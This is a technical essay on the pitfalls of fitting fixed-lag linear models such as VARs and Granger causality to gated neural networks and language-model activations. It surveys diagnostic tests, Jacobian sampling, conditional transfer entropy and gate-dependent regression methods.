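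A more flexible test would not remove the false link. When $x_2$ is close to $x_1$, the step probably belongs to the half in which $x_1$ acts, so $x_2$ does help to predict the target. Gao, Addanki and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Discovery in Semi-Stationary Time Series*, proved a related result for series whose mechanisms alternate periodically. Given unlimited discrete data and perfect tests of independence, an analysis that mixes the regimes finds every source that acts in any of them. The resulting graph has too many links for any single step, because it includes "illusory" parents, their term for sources that act only in other regimes. Linear fits, unlike perfect tests, are also subject to cancellation, so a pooled VAR can miss real links and add false ones in the same recording.

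### The argument against pooled fits

The case against using pooled fits on gated or attention-based networks has five premises:

1. In such a network, one unit's influence on another differs between contexts.
2. A recording of ordinary inputs mixes these contexts, and the variances and correlations of the sources differ between them as well.
3. A pooled fit converges to $A^*$, which weights each context by the covariance of its sources as well as by its frequency.
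4. However long the recording, $A^*$ can therefore be zero where an influence exists, and nonzero where none does.
5. Analysts read the fitted coefficient as the influence of one unit on another.

Analysts will therefore draw false conclusions from some pooled fits, and collecting more data of the same kind will not correct them. The same argument applies to a single linear model fitted to a language model's reasoning traces.

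The third and fourth premises are algebra. The first is true of the mechanisms in the previous sections, but a change of context need not change the mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five small language models for the connections that copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and found different connections for rare and common tokens. But the connections specific to one frequency band also worked for the others, and in all models above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the performance. When the researchers trained small transformers to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another, the same tests found two mechanisms. So pooling over token frequency may do little harm, at least for copying. Makou and colleagues did not test for differences between token positions, where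 Haklay and colleagues found cancellation.

The fifth premise remains, and a defender of pooled fits can reject it. They could argue that the coefficient is an average and should be read only as one, and that averages are useful.

### The defense: an average effect is a real quantity

Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024) give this defense its best mathematical support in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*. They study how an economy responds to shocks, such as a surprise change in interest rates. If the analyst observes a shock that is independent of everything else that affects the outcome, a linear VAR with enough lags estimates a weighted average of the shock's marginal effects, however nonlinear the economy is. No weight is negative, so if every marginal effect has the same sign, the estimate has that sign too. They also warn that a nonlinear model of the wrong form can do worse.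 For instance, adding a squared term can introduce negative weights and reverse the sign.

The result assumes independence, which recorded activations rarely have. In the first example above, the source's variance changes with the gate. In the third, the relation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ indicates whether $x_1$ is acting. When the analyst also adjusts for other variables, positive weights require that these variables cannot predict, even nonlinearly, what remains of the shock after linear adjustment. Units that all compute nonlinear functions of a shared input are unlikely to meet this condition.

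An experimenter who can run the network could create suitable shocks by adding a little random noise to the sources at every step, with the same variance in every context, and then regress the target on that noise. The regression would give 0.2 in the first example, which is the true time average. It would still give 0 in the second, because the true average influence there is zero. In the third it would give 0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. However, this method requires intervening on the network, and fixed-lag models are attractive because they need only recordings.

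Without such noise, the average is harder to interpret. The statistician David Freedman objected to White's approach, arguing that there is little point in knowing how precisely one has estimated the wrong parameter. Buja and colleagues reply that the parameter is not wrong but needs a useful interpretation, and they propose reading it as a weighted average of slopes. For a single source in a network, the coefficient is then the source's average influence over steps, with each step weighted by the squared deviation of the source from its mean. This average is well defined and useful for forecasting the target on similar text, but it is harder to see how to use it to explain the network's mechanism.

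### The average changes with the prompts

The averaging weights in $A^*$ depend on the recorded inputs, so the average describes both the network and the prompts. In the first example, the gate was open in 20% of steps and the pooled coefficient was 0.5. With the same network weights, the coefficient falls to 0.17 if the prompts open the gate in 5% of steps and rises to 0.8 if they open it in 50%.

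Two analysts could therefore record the same language model, one on computer code and the other on news articles, and publish different connection strengths without either having made a mistake. Buja and colleagues argue that, in general, when the true relationship is nonlinear, empirical studies with the same variables can estimate different slopes because their data fall in different regions. A sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), defines a regression quantity as well specified if it stays the same when the distribution of the predictors changes. By that standard, a pooled coefficient for a gated influence is misspecified.

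Engineers who model machines from measured signals have the same problem. If a system's output is the cube of a Gaussian input, the best linear coefficient is three times the input's variance, so doubling the input's amplitude makes the coefficient four times as large. *Linear System Identification in a Nonlinear Setting* (Schoukens, Vaes and Pintelon, 2016) showed the practical consequences with an electronic circuit that imitates a spring that stiffens as it stretches. A linear model fitted at one input level predicted the output reasonably well at or below that level but failed completely above it. Even at the original level, the estimates varied about 1.6 times as much as the model's error bounds implied.

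Schoukens and colleagues still defend linear models, which are familiar and take little effort to use, provided the user knows the conditions under which they hold. They recommend fitting the model to signals like those it will be used on. For a network, this means recording on the kind of text that the conclusions are about. The resulting average is more relevant, but it still mixes different contexts.

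### Why the average does not predict interventions

In the first example, adding 1 to the source changes the target by 0 when the gate is shut and by 1 when it is open. The pooled coefficient predicts a change of 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time. It also differs from the average effect over many randomly chosen steps, which is 0.2. In the second example, the coefficient predicts no effect, but the actual effect is either 1 or −1. In the third, it predicts that adding 1 to $x_2$ will raise the target by 0.24, but the target does not change.

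Balsells Rodas, Tu and Kjellström (2021), in *Causal Discovery from Conditionally Stationary Time-Series*, simulated series whose links depend on a changing state. They compared a neural model that assumes constant links with a version that lets the links vary with the state. On linear data with three variables and two states, the constant-link model classified 66% of links correctly and the state-aware model 94%. The constant-link model also predicted far worse, which would have warned an analyst in this case, but a model can make all of the errors described above and still forecast well.

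Prediction error was a much weaker sign of wrong links in a simulation of balls connected by springs, where the state changed whenever a ball hit a wall. On new data, the constant-link model got 69% of links right and the state-aware model got 79%, but their prediction errors were almost equal, at 0.00146 and 0.00138.

### Is the average good enough for screening?

A more modest defense is that a pooled fit only has to suggest which links to test by intervention. An average is adequate for this if an influence never changes sign and the sources' correlations and relative variances stay roughly constant. The pooled coefficient is then nonzero whenever the influence exists in some regime, and pooling does not create false links.

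For screening, missed links matter more than false ones because they never get tested. A link can be missed because its effects cancel out or because it is rarely active. Suppose a source has constant variance and acts with a coefficient of 1 in only 1% of steps. Its pooled coefficient is 0.01. If the source and the noise both have variance 1, the analyst needs nearly 40,000 steps for this coefficient to be likely to reach significance at the usual 5% level. If the analyst could identify the steps where the source acts and fit only those, a recording about a hundredth as long would be enough.

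Screening also usually involves ranking, since an analyst with thousands of candidate links tests the largest coefficients first. *Does Regression Produce Representative Causal Rankings?* (2024) shows that when effects vary, regression converges to a variance-weighted average instead of the average effect, and the two can rank links differently. A link with a constant coefficient of 0.3 has a larger average influence than the gated link in the first example, which averages 0.2, but the pooled fit gives the gated link 0.5 and ranks it first. An analyst looking for strong influences that occur only in some contexts may prefer that order, but it depends on the source being loud while the gate is open. In the quiet version of the example, the gated link gets 0.06 and ranks far lower, although its influence is just as strong whenever the gate opens.

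## How to tell that a fixed-lag model is wrong

An analyst can't tell from pooled coefficients alone whether the influences between units are constant. To find out, they can examine the residuals, fit parts of the recording separately or, with access to the network's weights, compute derivatives.

### Correlated residuals

The cheapest check needs only the residuals. A series is white if it has no correlation with its own past, and a portmanteau test combines the correlations at many lags into one number. For a single series of $n$ steps, the usual choice is the Ljung–Box statistic,

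$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k},$$

where $r_k$ is the correlation between residuals $k$ steps apart. If the model has enough lags, $Q$ should be close to $m$ minus the number of fitted lags. *Order determination in general vector autoregressions* describes a version for many series, which regresses the residuals on earlier residuals and the original predictors.

Testing the residuals for correlation catches missing lags. For the cell whose forget gate is 0.5 in half of the sequences and 0.99 in the other half, a pooled one-lag model leaves a correlation of −0.10 between successive residuals, which a recording of about a thousand steps should reveal. The standard response is to add lags until the test passes. The model then passes, even though one lag is correct in every sequence. Adding lags works for any stationary series, because the best linear prediction from the entire past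 always leaves white residuals. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that the coefficients are constant.

### A gate that leaves white residuals

Sometimes the residuals are white with no lags at all. Let

$$y_t = s_t\, x_{t-1},$$

where $x$ is Gaussian white noise with variance 1 and $s_t$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of everything else. The covariance between the target and its source is

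$$E[y_t\, x_{t-1}] = E[s_t]\,E[x_{t-1}^2] = 0 \times 1 = 0 .$$

The target's covariances with the source at all other lags, and with its own past, are zero for the same reason. Every coefficient in the fitted model is therefore zero, linear Granger causality is zero, and the residual is $y_t$, which is white. Yet the source exactly determines the target's magnitude, but not its sign.

No test on the target's residuals alone can detect this. Randomly flipping the sign of a Gaussian variable leaves its distribution unchanged, so $y$ on its own is ordinary Gaussian noise. A successful check must also use the source or the sign.

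### The size and shape of the residuals

Checking the shape of the residuals' distribution takes hardly more work. If the model pools several regimes, the distribution can have several peaks, as researchers found in language models' reasoning traces, or heavy tails. These effects are often small. For example, the previous section described a gate that is shut in 80% of steps and has a louder source while it is open. With Gaussian signals and noise of variance 1, the residuals for that gate have a kurtosis (a measure of heavy tails) of 3.14, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, and detecting the difference takes about 10,000 steps. Activations are rarely Gaussian even without a gate, so non-Gaussian residuals are weak evidence of one.

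Changing variance in the residuals is more informative. The McLeod–Li test applies a portmanteau test to the squared residuals, so it detects stretches of unusually large errors. Lee, White and Granger (1993), in *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*, tried it on the series $y_t = 0.7\,y_{t-1}\,\varepsilon_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise. This series has the same covariances as white noise, despite its product term. With 200 steps, the test detected the nonlinearity in 90% of simulations. Psaradakis and Vávra report in *Portmanteau Tests for Linearity of Stationary Time Series* (2016) that correlating residuals with squared residuals detects many kinds of nonlinearity better than correlating squared residuals with each other.

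The random-sign example passes all of these tests as long as they use only the target's residuals. But if the analyst regresses the squared residuals of $y$ on the squared past values of $x$, the fit is perfect, because $y_t^2 = x_{t-1}^2$. This regression takes little compute and doesn't require a record of the sign.

However, the variance of the errors can change while every coefficient stays constant. *Testing for breaks in variance structures with smooth changes* (2017) studies autoregressions in which this happens. In a network, the unrecorded input could easily have the same effect, for example if some passages of text drive the units more strongly than others.

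### Fitting contexts separately

A Chow test, after the economist Gregory Chow, compares the pooled fit with separate fits to two groups of steps. If each fit has $q$ coefficients, the statistic is

$$F = \frac{(R_{\text{pooled}} - R_1 - R_2)/q}{(R_1 + R_2)/(n-2q)},$$

where each $R$ is a sum of squared residuals. The groups can be nouns and verbs, early and late positions, or steps with low and high values of a gate. Suppose a gate takes all values between 0 and 1 equally often, independently of the source it multiplies. The pooled coefficient is 0.5, but fits to the four quarters of the gate's range give 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

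The result depends on the choice of groups. In the random-sign example, splitting by sign gives coefficients of $+1$ and $-1$ with no residual, whereas splitting by position gives a coefficient of zero in both groups. Splitting by an imperfect proxy for the sign detects part of the effect. For example, if the sign is positive 60% of the time for one type of token and 40% for the other, the coefficients are $0.2$ and $-0.2$, and the separate fits explain 4% of the variance.

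Some splits produce different slopes even when there is no modulator. Splitting by the source's own value gives different slopes for any effect that is curved but fixed. Splitting by the target's value gives misleading slopes within the groups, even when the process is linear. An unrecorded common cause can also change a coefficient from one group to another, as in the false gate example.

The standard $F$ test also assumes that the noise has the same variance in both groups. *Testing for time-varying properties under misspecified conditional mean and variance* (2019) allows for unequal variance in tests for coefficients that change over time. It fits the constant model, multiplies each residual by a random number, and uses the results as noise in an artificial series with constant coefficients. Repeating this many times shows how large the test statistic gets by chance when the noise variance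 changes over time.

### General tests for nonlinearity

An analyst who does not know which groups to compare can instead test whether any nonlinear function of the predictors helps explain the residuals. For $p$ predictors, Tsay's test uses all $p(p+1)/2$ pairwise products, including squares.

The test proposed by Lee and colleagues uses a small neural network with random weights. It computes sigmoid functions of 10 random combinations of the predictors, reduces them to two or three components, and regresses the linear model's residuals on those components. If the linear model is adequate, the share of variance this regression explains, multiplied by the number of observations $n$, follows a known distribution.

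In simulations with 200 steps, neither test was always better. The neural test detected the product series above in 58% of runs and Tsay's in 39%. In another series, the coefficient was 0.9 after values between −1 and 1, and −0.3 otherwise. The neural test detected this in 80% of runs, but Tsay's in only 4%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. Tsay's test usually missed it because the effect of the previous value reverses when that value changes sign, while its square stays the same, so the two do not correlate. By the earlier definition, this series has a fixed nonlinear effect and no modulator, so a rejection does not establish input-dependent influence.

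Random weights also make the neural test somewhat erratic. Five draws on the US unemployment series gave $p$-values from 0.07 to 0.975. Lee, Xi and Zhang developed a version with many more random units in *Testing for Neglected Nonlinearity Using Artificial Neural Networks with Many Randomized Hidden Unit Activations* (2013).

Both tests concern the target's expected value given the predictors. In the random-sign example, that value is zero whatever $x$ was, so unless the sign is among the predictors, there is no effect on the expected value to detect. A naive version of Tsay's test would still reject often. With $x_{t-1}$ as the only predictor, it checks whether $y_t$ correlates with $x_{t-1}^2$. Because the errors are largest where $x_{t-1}^2$ is large, the test statistic is five times too large on average, and the test rejects in 38% of samples instead of 5%, however long the recording.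 Standard errors that allow for changing variance bring the rejection rate back to 5%.

Recording the sign helps only if the analyst uses its current value. Earlier signs don't help because each sign is independent of the previous ones. If $s_t$ is a predictor, Tsay's products include $s_t x_{t-1}$, which explains the target completely.

### Products of source and gate

If the analyst has a particular gate in mind, the most direct test is to regress the residuals on the source times the gate, together with the original predictors. Bucci (2024), in *A sequential test procedure for the choice of the number of regimes*, gives a version for cases where only the variable that drives the gate is available. Suppose that

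$$y_t = a\,x_{t-1} + b\,g(z_t)\,x_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad g(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(z-c)}} .$$

When $b = 0$, the slope $\gamma$ and the midpoint $c$ have no effect on the data, so standard test theory fails if $g$ is fitted directly. Bucci therefore replaces the gate with a polynomial. To first order, $g(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\gamma}{4}(z-c)$, so the gated term becomes a multiple of $x_{t-1}$ plus a multiple of $z_t x_{t-1}$. One then tests whether the coefficient on $z_t x_{t-1}$ is zero. Higher-order approximations add terms such as $z_t^2 x_{t-1}$. If $z_t$ is the position in the recording, the same regression tests for drift.

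This test has the most power when the guessed product is right and none when it is badly wrong. In the random-sign example, $s_t x_{t-1}$ explains all of the residual variance, while the product of $x_{t-1}$ with an unrelated unit explains none. Testing every product takes a lot of computation, since 100 units give a million combinations of source, modulator and target. At the 5% level, about 50,000 combinations would look significant even if no unit modulated any influence.

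A fixed nonlinear effect can also be mistaken for gating. If a source has a quadratic effect and the supposed gate closely follows the source, the product of the two will resemble the squared term missing from the regression. The analyst should therefore include the source's own powers in the regression.

### When every test rejects

These tests come mainly from economics, where a few hundred observations are common. An analyst of a language model can record millions of tokens in an afternoon, and with a million steps, a single added term is significant at the 5% level if it explains four millionths of the residual variance. We also know without testing that a transformer is not linear.

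The gate described earlier is nearly constant (mean 0.9, standard deviation 0.05), so its variation hardly matters. But if the source and the noise both have variance 1, a product test will probably still reject the fixed-lag model after about 3,000 steps. It is more useful to measure how much the richer model improves predictions on texts it was not fitted to, and how much the coefficients differ between contexts relative to their average. Resampling whole texts instead of single tokens gives more accurate error bars, because tokens from the same text are not independent.

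Effect sizes also need to be broken down by context, because a gate that rarely closes, like the earlier one that closed only after "not", barely changes the overall figure.

### Sampling the Jacobian

Unlike an economist, someone analyzing a trained network can compute a Jacobian entry $J_{ij}$ in many contexts and compare its spread with its mean. If the entry has mean $\bar J$ and variance $v$ across contexts, the ratio already used for gates, $v/(\bar J^2 + v)$, measures how much of the influence a constant would miss. For a gate that is open in 20% of steps and shut in the rest, the mean is 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.4, and the ratio is 80%. In the random-sign example, the derivative is $s_t$, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the ratio is 100%.

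Each derivative is exact up to rounding, so estimation noise doesn't inflate the spread as it would with coefficients fitted to short stretches. But saturation may cause part of the spread. The analyst can separate its effect from a modulator's by plotting the derivative against the source's value, because only spread among steps with similar source values indicates a modulator.

Measuring a hundred target units in 200 contexts takes about 20,000 backward passes, which is manageable and enough for a first look. Computing full Jacobians is also possible. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) uses them to analyze the layers of trained language models.

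Using the mean alone would bring back the problem of the pooled fit. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average Jacobians over token positions and 1,000 prompts to find which words an activation generally disposes a model to produce. They average to remove whatever is specific to one prompt. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example of what this can hide. One direction in the activations has the same effect in every context, while another has an effect that changes sign between contexts. Averaging preserves the first effect but cancels the second, even if the second direction carries almost all of the variance in the activations.

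### What "Priors in Time" shows

The study by Lubana and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that language-model activations violate the assumptions of a standard VAR. They compared activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with surrogates, which are artificial data that keep some properties of the original and remove others.

Autocorrelation was measured as the similarity between a token's activation vector and the vectors 5 to 20 positions earlier. The surrogate replaced each similarity with the average for its lag, so its similarities at a given lag could not vary across positions, unlike those in the real data.

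They also estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the activations at a given position vary across texts. If the variation is equal in $k$ directions, the measure equals $k$. It rose steadily with position but stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the token positions within each text, again as expected from the construction.

Their third finding, the figure of up to 80% for the projection onto the previous 500 vectors, is weakened by chance overlap as well as by its changing weights. Gemma's vectors have 2,304 entries, so 500 unrelated vectors spread evenly over all directions would account for 22%. The same study trained an attention module to reconstruct Gemma's activations from earlier ones. On its own, the module explained only 29 to 40% of the variance, even though it could use the current activation to choose among the earlier ones.

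The first two findings mean that covariances pooled over positions do not describe any particular position. They do not show that influences change, because a network with constant coefficients can produce both effects when every text has a beginning. If $z_t = 0.95\,z_{t-1} + e_t$ starts from zero, the correlation between values ten steps apart rises from 0.23 at step 11 to 0.60 later on, although the coefficient stays at 0.95. Dimension can also grow with position. In a chain of units that all start at zero, where the first receives random input and each of the others copies its neighbor's previous value, one unit varies after one step and two vary after two steps. The dimension keeps growing until the input reaches the end of the chain.

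Such start-up effects last only as long as the network's memory. They could explain growth over hundreds of tokens only if decay were very slow or lags were very long, so this explanation is less plausible for a language model, but still possible. The text itself may also change with position.

Persistent content can also produce correlation when the coefficients don't change. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some features to stay similar from one token to the next, and these captured a text's topic better than standard features did. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, tested how much such features matter for autocorrelation in five language models. Removing one persistent feature lowered the autocorrelation during its active stretches by 3 to 13%, while removing a briefly active feature changed it by at most 0.7%.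 Part of the autocorrelation remained when they shuffled the tokens within each text. That part comes from differences in average activation between texts, and subtracting each text's mean removes it.

A better surrogate for testing a fixed-lag model would be data simulated from the fitted model. The analyst would start the simulation from the real network's initial values, feed it residuals resampled from the same positions, and measure autocorrelation and dimension again. If these varied with position as they do in the real activations, the findings would be compatible with constant coefficients. If they did not, the fixed-lag model would have failed, but the cause could be a missing lag or an ordinary nonlinearity rather than context-dependent influence.

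## Conditioning on gate values or token context

If a gate changes one unit's influence on another and the recording includes that gate, an analyst can estimate the influence separately for each gate value. An analyst who has only the text can estimate it separately for each type of token. Each estimate then averages over steps that are more alike than the steps in the recording as a whole.

### Conditional transfer entropy

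The information-theoretic version of this repair adds the gate $s$ to the variables that transfer entropy conditions on:

$$T_{x\to y\mid s} = H(y_t \mid y^-, s_t) - H(y_t \mid y^-, x^-, s_t).$$

Transfer entropy conditioned on gate values or token context is called conditional transfer entropy. The conditioning set can include the current gate value because the network computes the gate before it updates the target. If the set contains every other source of the target, *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008) calls the result complete transfer entropy.

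If the source in the random-sign example $y_t = s_t\,x_{t-1}$ is, like the sign, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the target has 1 bit of entropy. For either value of $x_{t-1}$, $y_t$ is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so the source alone provides 0 bits of information about the target. If $s_t$ is also known, the source determines the target and provides 1 bit. Ordinary transfer entropy was above zero for the Gaussian source because the target's magnitude depended on the source's, but here every magnitude is 1, so it is zero.

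This is the exclusive-or function (XOR) in another notation. The source alone gives 0 bits only when the two signs are equally likely. Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2024) calculated in *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* that if the sign is positive in 80% of steps, the source gives 0.28 bits alone and still 1 bit once the sign is known. An unconditional analysis can therefore detect some of the source's influence when a gate favors one setting.

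Conditional transfer entropy averages over gate values, and it helps to examine each value separately, as *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (2025) does. If a gate passes on a binary source in 20% of steps and blocks it in the rest, the source gives 1 bit when the gate is open and 0 when it is shut, for an average of 0.2 bits. In the random-sign example, the source gives 1 bit under either sign. Because the measure doesn't distinguish positive from negative influence, this method can detect a gate that opens and shuts but can't show that an influence has reversed.

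### Whose bit is it?

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, object to reading any of these numbers as information that flows from source to target. In their first example, a binary target is the XOR of its own previous value and the source's previous value. Transfer entropy from the source is 1 bit, but neither the source nor the target's past gives any information about the target alone, so the bit could equally be credited to the target's past. In their second example, the target is the XOR of two separate sources. Transfer entropy from each source is zero. After conditioning on the other source, it is 1 bit from each, although the target has only 1 bit to explain.

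Conditioning removes redundant information, which both variables provide, and adds synergy, which is available only from the two together. *Information Flows?* describes transfer entropy as the sum of the source's unique information and this synergy. According to *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014), the same is true of linear Granger causality in Gaussian systems.

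When studying a network, this is a good reason not to add up conditional transfer entropies or draw them as separate flows, but a weaker reason not to use them to find influences. In the random-sign example, flipping the source while holding the sign fixed flips the target, so a positive conditional transfer entropy is correct. Kořenek and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a source counts as a cause only if its information stays positive whatever other variables the analyst conditions on. By that rule, only the pair is a cause when the source and the sign are both balanced. When the sign is positive in 80% of steps, the source becomes a cause but the sign doesn't. The wiring is identical in both cases, so the rule is poorly suited to describing it.

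### State-dependent and state-independent transfer

*Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (Williams and Beer, 2011) separates transfer entropy into two measures. State-independent transfer is the unique information that the source provides regardless of the target's current state. State-dependent transfer is the synergistic information that the source provides only in combination with that state.

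Their example has a random binary source and a binary target. If the target is 0, it copies the source at the next step. If the target is 1, it takes the opposite of the source's value with probability $d$ and copies it otherwise. Total transfer is $1 - H(d)/2$ bits, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The target's own past is uninformative here, so the state-independent part is the information the source gives alone, $1 - H(d/2)$ bits.

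| $d$ | Total transfer (bits) | State-independent | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Total transfer is the same in the first and last rows, although the source's effect is constant in one and reverses with the target's state in the other. Williams and Beer also analyzed recordings from a patient with sleep apnea. State-independent transfer between heart rate and breathing was indistinguishable from zero in both directions. Heart rate gave the most information about breathing when chest volume was low, somewhat less when it was high, and very little in between.

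In this split, only the target's own past can be the modulator. When the modulator is a separate gate, Williams and Beer divide the transfer from the two sources into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. If the gate and the source always have the same value, all the transfer is redundant, and observation alone cannot establish which of them drives the target.

The split also depends on how the analyst defines one of its parts, because with two sources there are four quantities (redundancy, synergy and two unique parts) but only three equations. Riedl and Rosas explain in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) that researchers have proposed many definitions, some based on incompatible requirements, and none is best for every purpose. In one case in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012), switching definitions changes all of the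 transfer from state-independent to state-dependent.

Synergy can also occur without gating. Let $y = x_1 + x_2 + e$, where all three terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Each source alone gives $\tfrac12\log_2 1.5 \approx 0.29$ bits about $y$, and both together give $\tfrac12\log_2 3 \approx 0.79$. A common definition for Gaussian variables sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source values, which leaves no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. The synergy arises because knowing one source removes some of the uncertainty that obscured the other, even though neither source modulates the other.

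This limits what one can conclude from a recent application to language models. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) recorded the size of each attention head's output while several models generated 100-token answers, then computed a time-lagged form of synergy for every pair of heads. Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered scores on math problems more than adding it to random heads. So the measure identifies heads that matter for performance, but it doesn't show that these heads gate one another. The size of a head's output also doesn't show what the head copied.

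### Coefficients that depend on the gate

The regression version keeps the linear model and lets its coefficients vary with a recorded variable $z_t$, such as a gate:

$$y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} A_k(z_t)\, y_{t-k} + e_t .$$

Statisticians call this a functional-coefficient autoregression. Control engineers use closely related linear parameter-varying models for machines such as aircraft, whose response to the controls changes with airspeed. The coefficients can be positive or negative, unlike transfer entropy, so they can show that an influence has changed sign.

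If $z$ is a label with a few values, the analyst fits one regression for each value. If $z$ is continuous, the analyst can estimate the coefficients at a chosen value $z_0$ by giving more weight to steps where the gate was close to it:

$$\hat A(z_0) = \Big(\sum_t w_t\, y_t x_t^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_t w_t\, x_t x_t^\top\Big)^{-1}, \qquad w_t = K\!\left(\frac{z_t - z_0}{h}\right).$$

Here $x_t$ holds all the past values, $K$ is a bell-shaped function, and $h$ sets how close a step's gate value must be to the chosen value to get much weight. Without the weights, this is the pooled fit. A small $h$ reduces averaging over different gate values but uses fewer steps, so the estimate becomes noisier. The regressions need a separate intercept for each gate value to account for changes in the means.

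An LSTM cell provides a simple check. If $z_t$ is the forget gate, the fitted coefficient on $c_{t-1}$ plotted against the gate value should form a straight line with slope 1, at least if the newly written content is unrelated to the old content. Other influences in an LSTM depend on several gates at once. Dividing each of the three gates into ten ranges gives 1,000 combinations, many of which may rarely occur.

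If every coefficient is a linear function of $z$, the model becomes an ordinary regression with product terms. An unrecorded gate can also be estimated as part of such a model.

### GVAR

Choosing $z$ by hand is impractical when any unit could be a modulator. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, train a network to compute the coefficients from the recorded activity. Their generalised vector autoregression (GVAR) has the form

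$$y_t = \sum_{k=1}^{p} \Psi_k(y_{t-k})\, y_{t-k} + e_t ,$$

where each $\Psi_k$ is a small neural network that outputs a full matrix of coefficients. One penalty during training pushes coefficients toward zero, and another discourages them from changing between successive steps. If the second penalty is strong enough, the coefficients stop changing and GVAR becomes an ordinary VAR with a penalty on its coefficients.

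Marcinkevičs and Vogt tested GVAR on simulations with known links, including Lorenz 96, a simple model of the atmosphere whose equations contain products of variables. With 20 variables and 500 steps, GVAR's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true links and on absent ones) was 0.98, against 0.84 for a VAR. In a more strongly nonlinear setting, the scores were 0.89 and 0.59. GVAR did less well on simulated brain-imaging data with 200 steps, scoring 0.65 against 0.73 for another neural method. In a simulation of predators and prey, it identified the signs of the influences almost perfectly. These tests measure whether GVAR finds the right links and their overall signs, but not whether its coefficients change at the right steps. Marcinkevičs and Vogt leave inferring links that vary over time to future work.

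GVAR's form suggests three problems when it is applied to gated networks. First, its coefficients at lag $k$ depend only on activity at lag $k$, so it can represent a gate and a source that act at the same lag, but not a direct product of a gate value from one step ago and a source value from three steps ago.

Second, the coefficients are not unique. The model can represent the product $s\,x$ as a coefficient $s$ on the source $x$, a coefficient $x$ on the gate $s$, or half of each, with identical predictions. If both variables are $\pm1$ and change equally often, both of GVAR's penalties are lowest for the even split. The fitted coefficient on the source is then $s/2$, half of the true derivative. If the gate changes much more slowly than the source, the smoothness penalty favors the correct assignment.

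Third, GVAR scores a link at each lag by the median absolute coefficient over all steps. Taking absolute values first prevents opposite signs from canceling, as they can in a pooled fit. But a link whose gate is open in only 20% of steps has a median coefficient of zero, so GVAR would miss it even if it estimated every coefficient correctly. A high percentile would be better than the median for finding occasional influences.

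### Gates that depend on the source

In a real network, a gate depends on the same activity as the source and the target, so selecting steps by the gate's value can make the source appear to influence the target when it doesn't. Conditioning on the gate would be straightforward if something outside the network set it at random.

Suppose a source $s_{t-1}$ and the current input $u_t$ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The target is $r_t = u_t + \text{noise}$, so the source has no effect on it. A gate elsewhere in the network opens when $s_{t-1} + u_t > 0$. In the pooled data, the coefficient of the target on the source is correctly 0. Now select the steps with an open gate. If the source was low in one of those steps, the input must have been high, or the gate would have been shut. The selected steps therefore have a covariance of $-1/\pi$ between source and input, while the source's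 variance falls to $1 - 1/\pi$. The coefficient becomes

$$\frac{-1/\pi}{1-1/\pi} \approx -0.47 ,$$

and by symmetry it is the same when the gate is shut. If the gate opens only when the sum exceeds 1.5, which happens in about 14% of steps, the coefficient is −0.68 with the gate open and −0.21 with it shut. This looks just like a gate that modulates a real link.

Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, call this selection bias and describe a second difficulty, the support problem. Selecting on a gate can narrow the range of the source until an effect is no longer visible. For example, if the target is $r = \max(s, 0)$, a fixed function of the source $s$ with no modulator, and a gate opens whenever $s > 0$, fitting the two gate states separately gives a coefficient of 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is shut. But if an experimenter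 held the gate shut and raised the source from −1 to 2, the target would rise from 0 to 2. The shut-gate fit misses this effect because its data contain no positive source values.

Both problems have partial remedies. In the first example, adding the input to the regression prevents selection bias, because the gate then depends only on variables that the regression holds constant. In general, the analyst should include everything the gate is computed from, which can be read from the network's architecture. For the support problem, the analyst can restrict the comparison to source values that occur in both contexts. If the ranges do not overlap, the analyst needs a derivative or an intervention instead.

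Günther and colleagues offer a more automatic remedy. A gate changes the links into the units it acts on, whereas selecting data by the gate's value creates false links among the units that feed into the gate. Their algorithm therefore tests two variables within a single context only when the context variable is among those it controls for, and otherwise uses the pooled data. On simulated systems of eight variables, the algorithm produced fewer false links than analyzing each context separately, though errors rose when it also had to find the context variable's own links. It assumes no hidden common causes and does not yet cover time series.

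### Missing modulators and coarse labels

Conditioning also requires the right modulator. Balsells Rodas and colleagues distinguish cases where the changing state is recorded, can be inferred from a variable recorded at the same moment, or depends on earlier events. They consider the problem ill-defined if the data do not determine the state at all. Regimes that are hidden but can be inferred call for switching models. Their method assumes that the source's state selects the links, whereas an LSTM's input and forget gates belong to the target.

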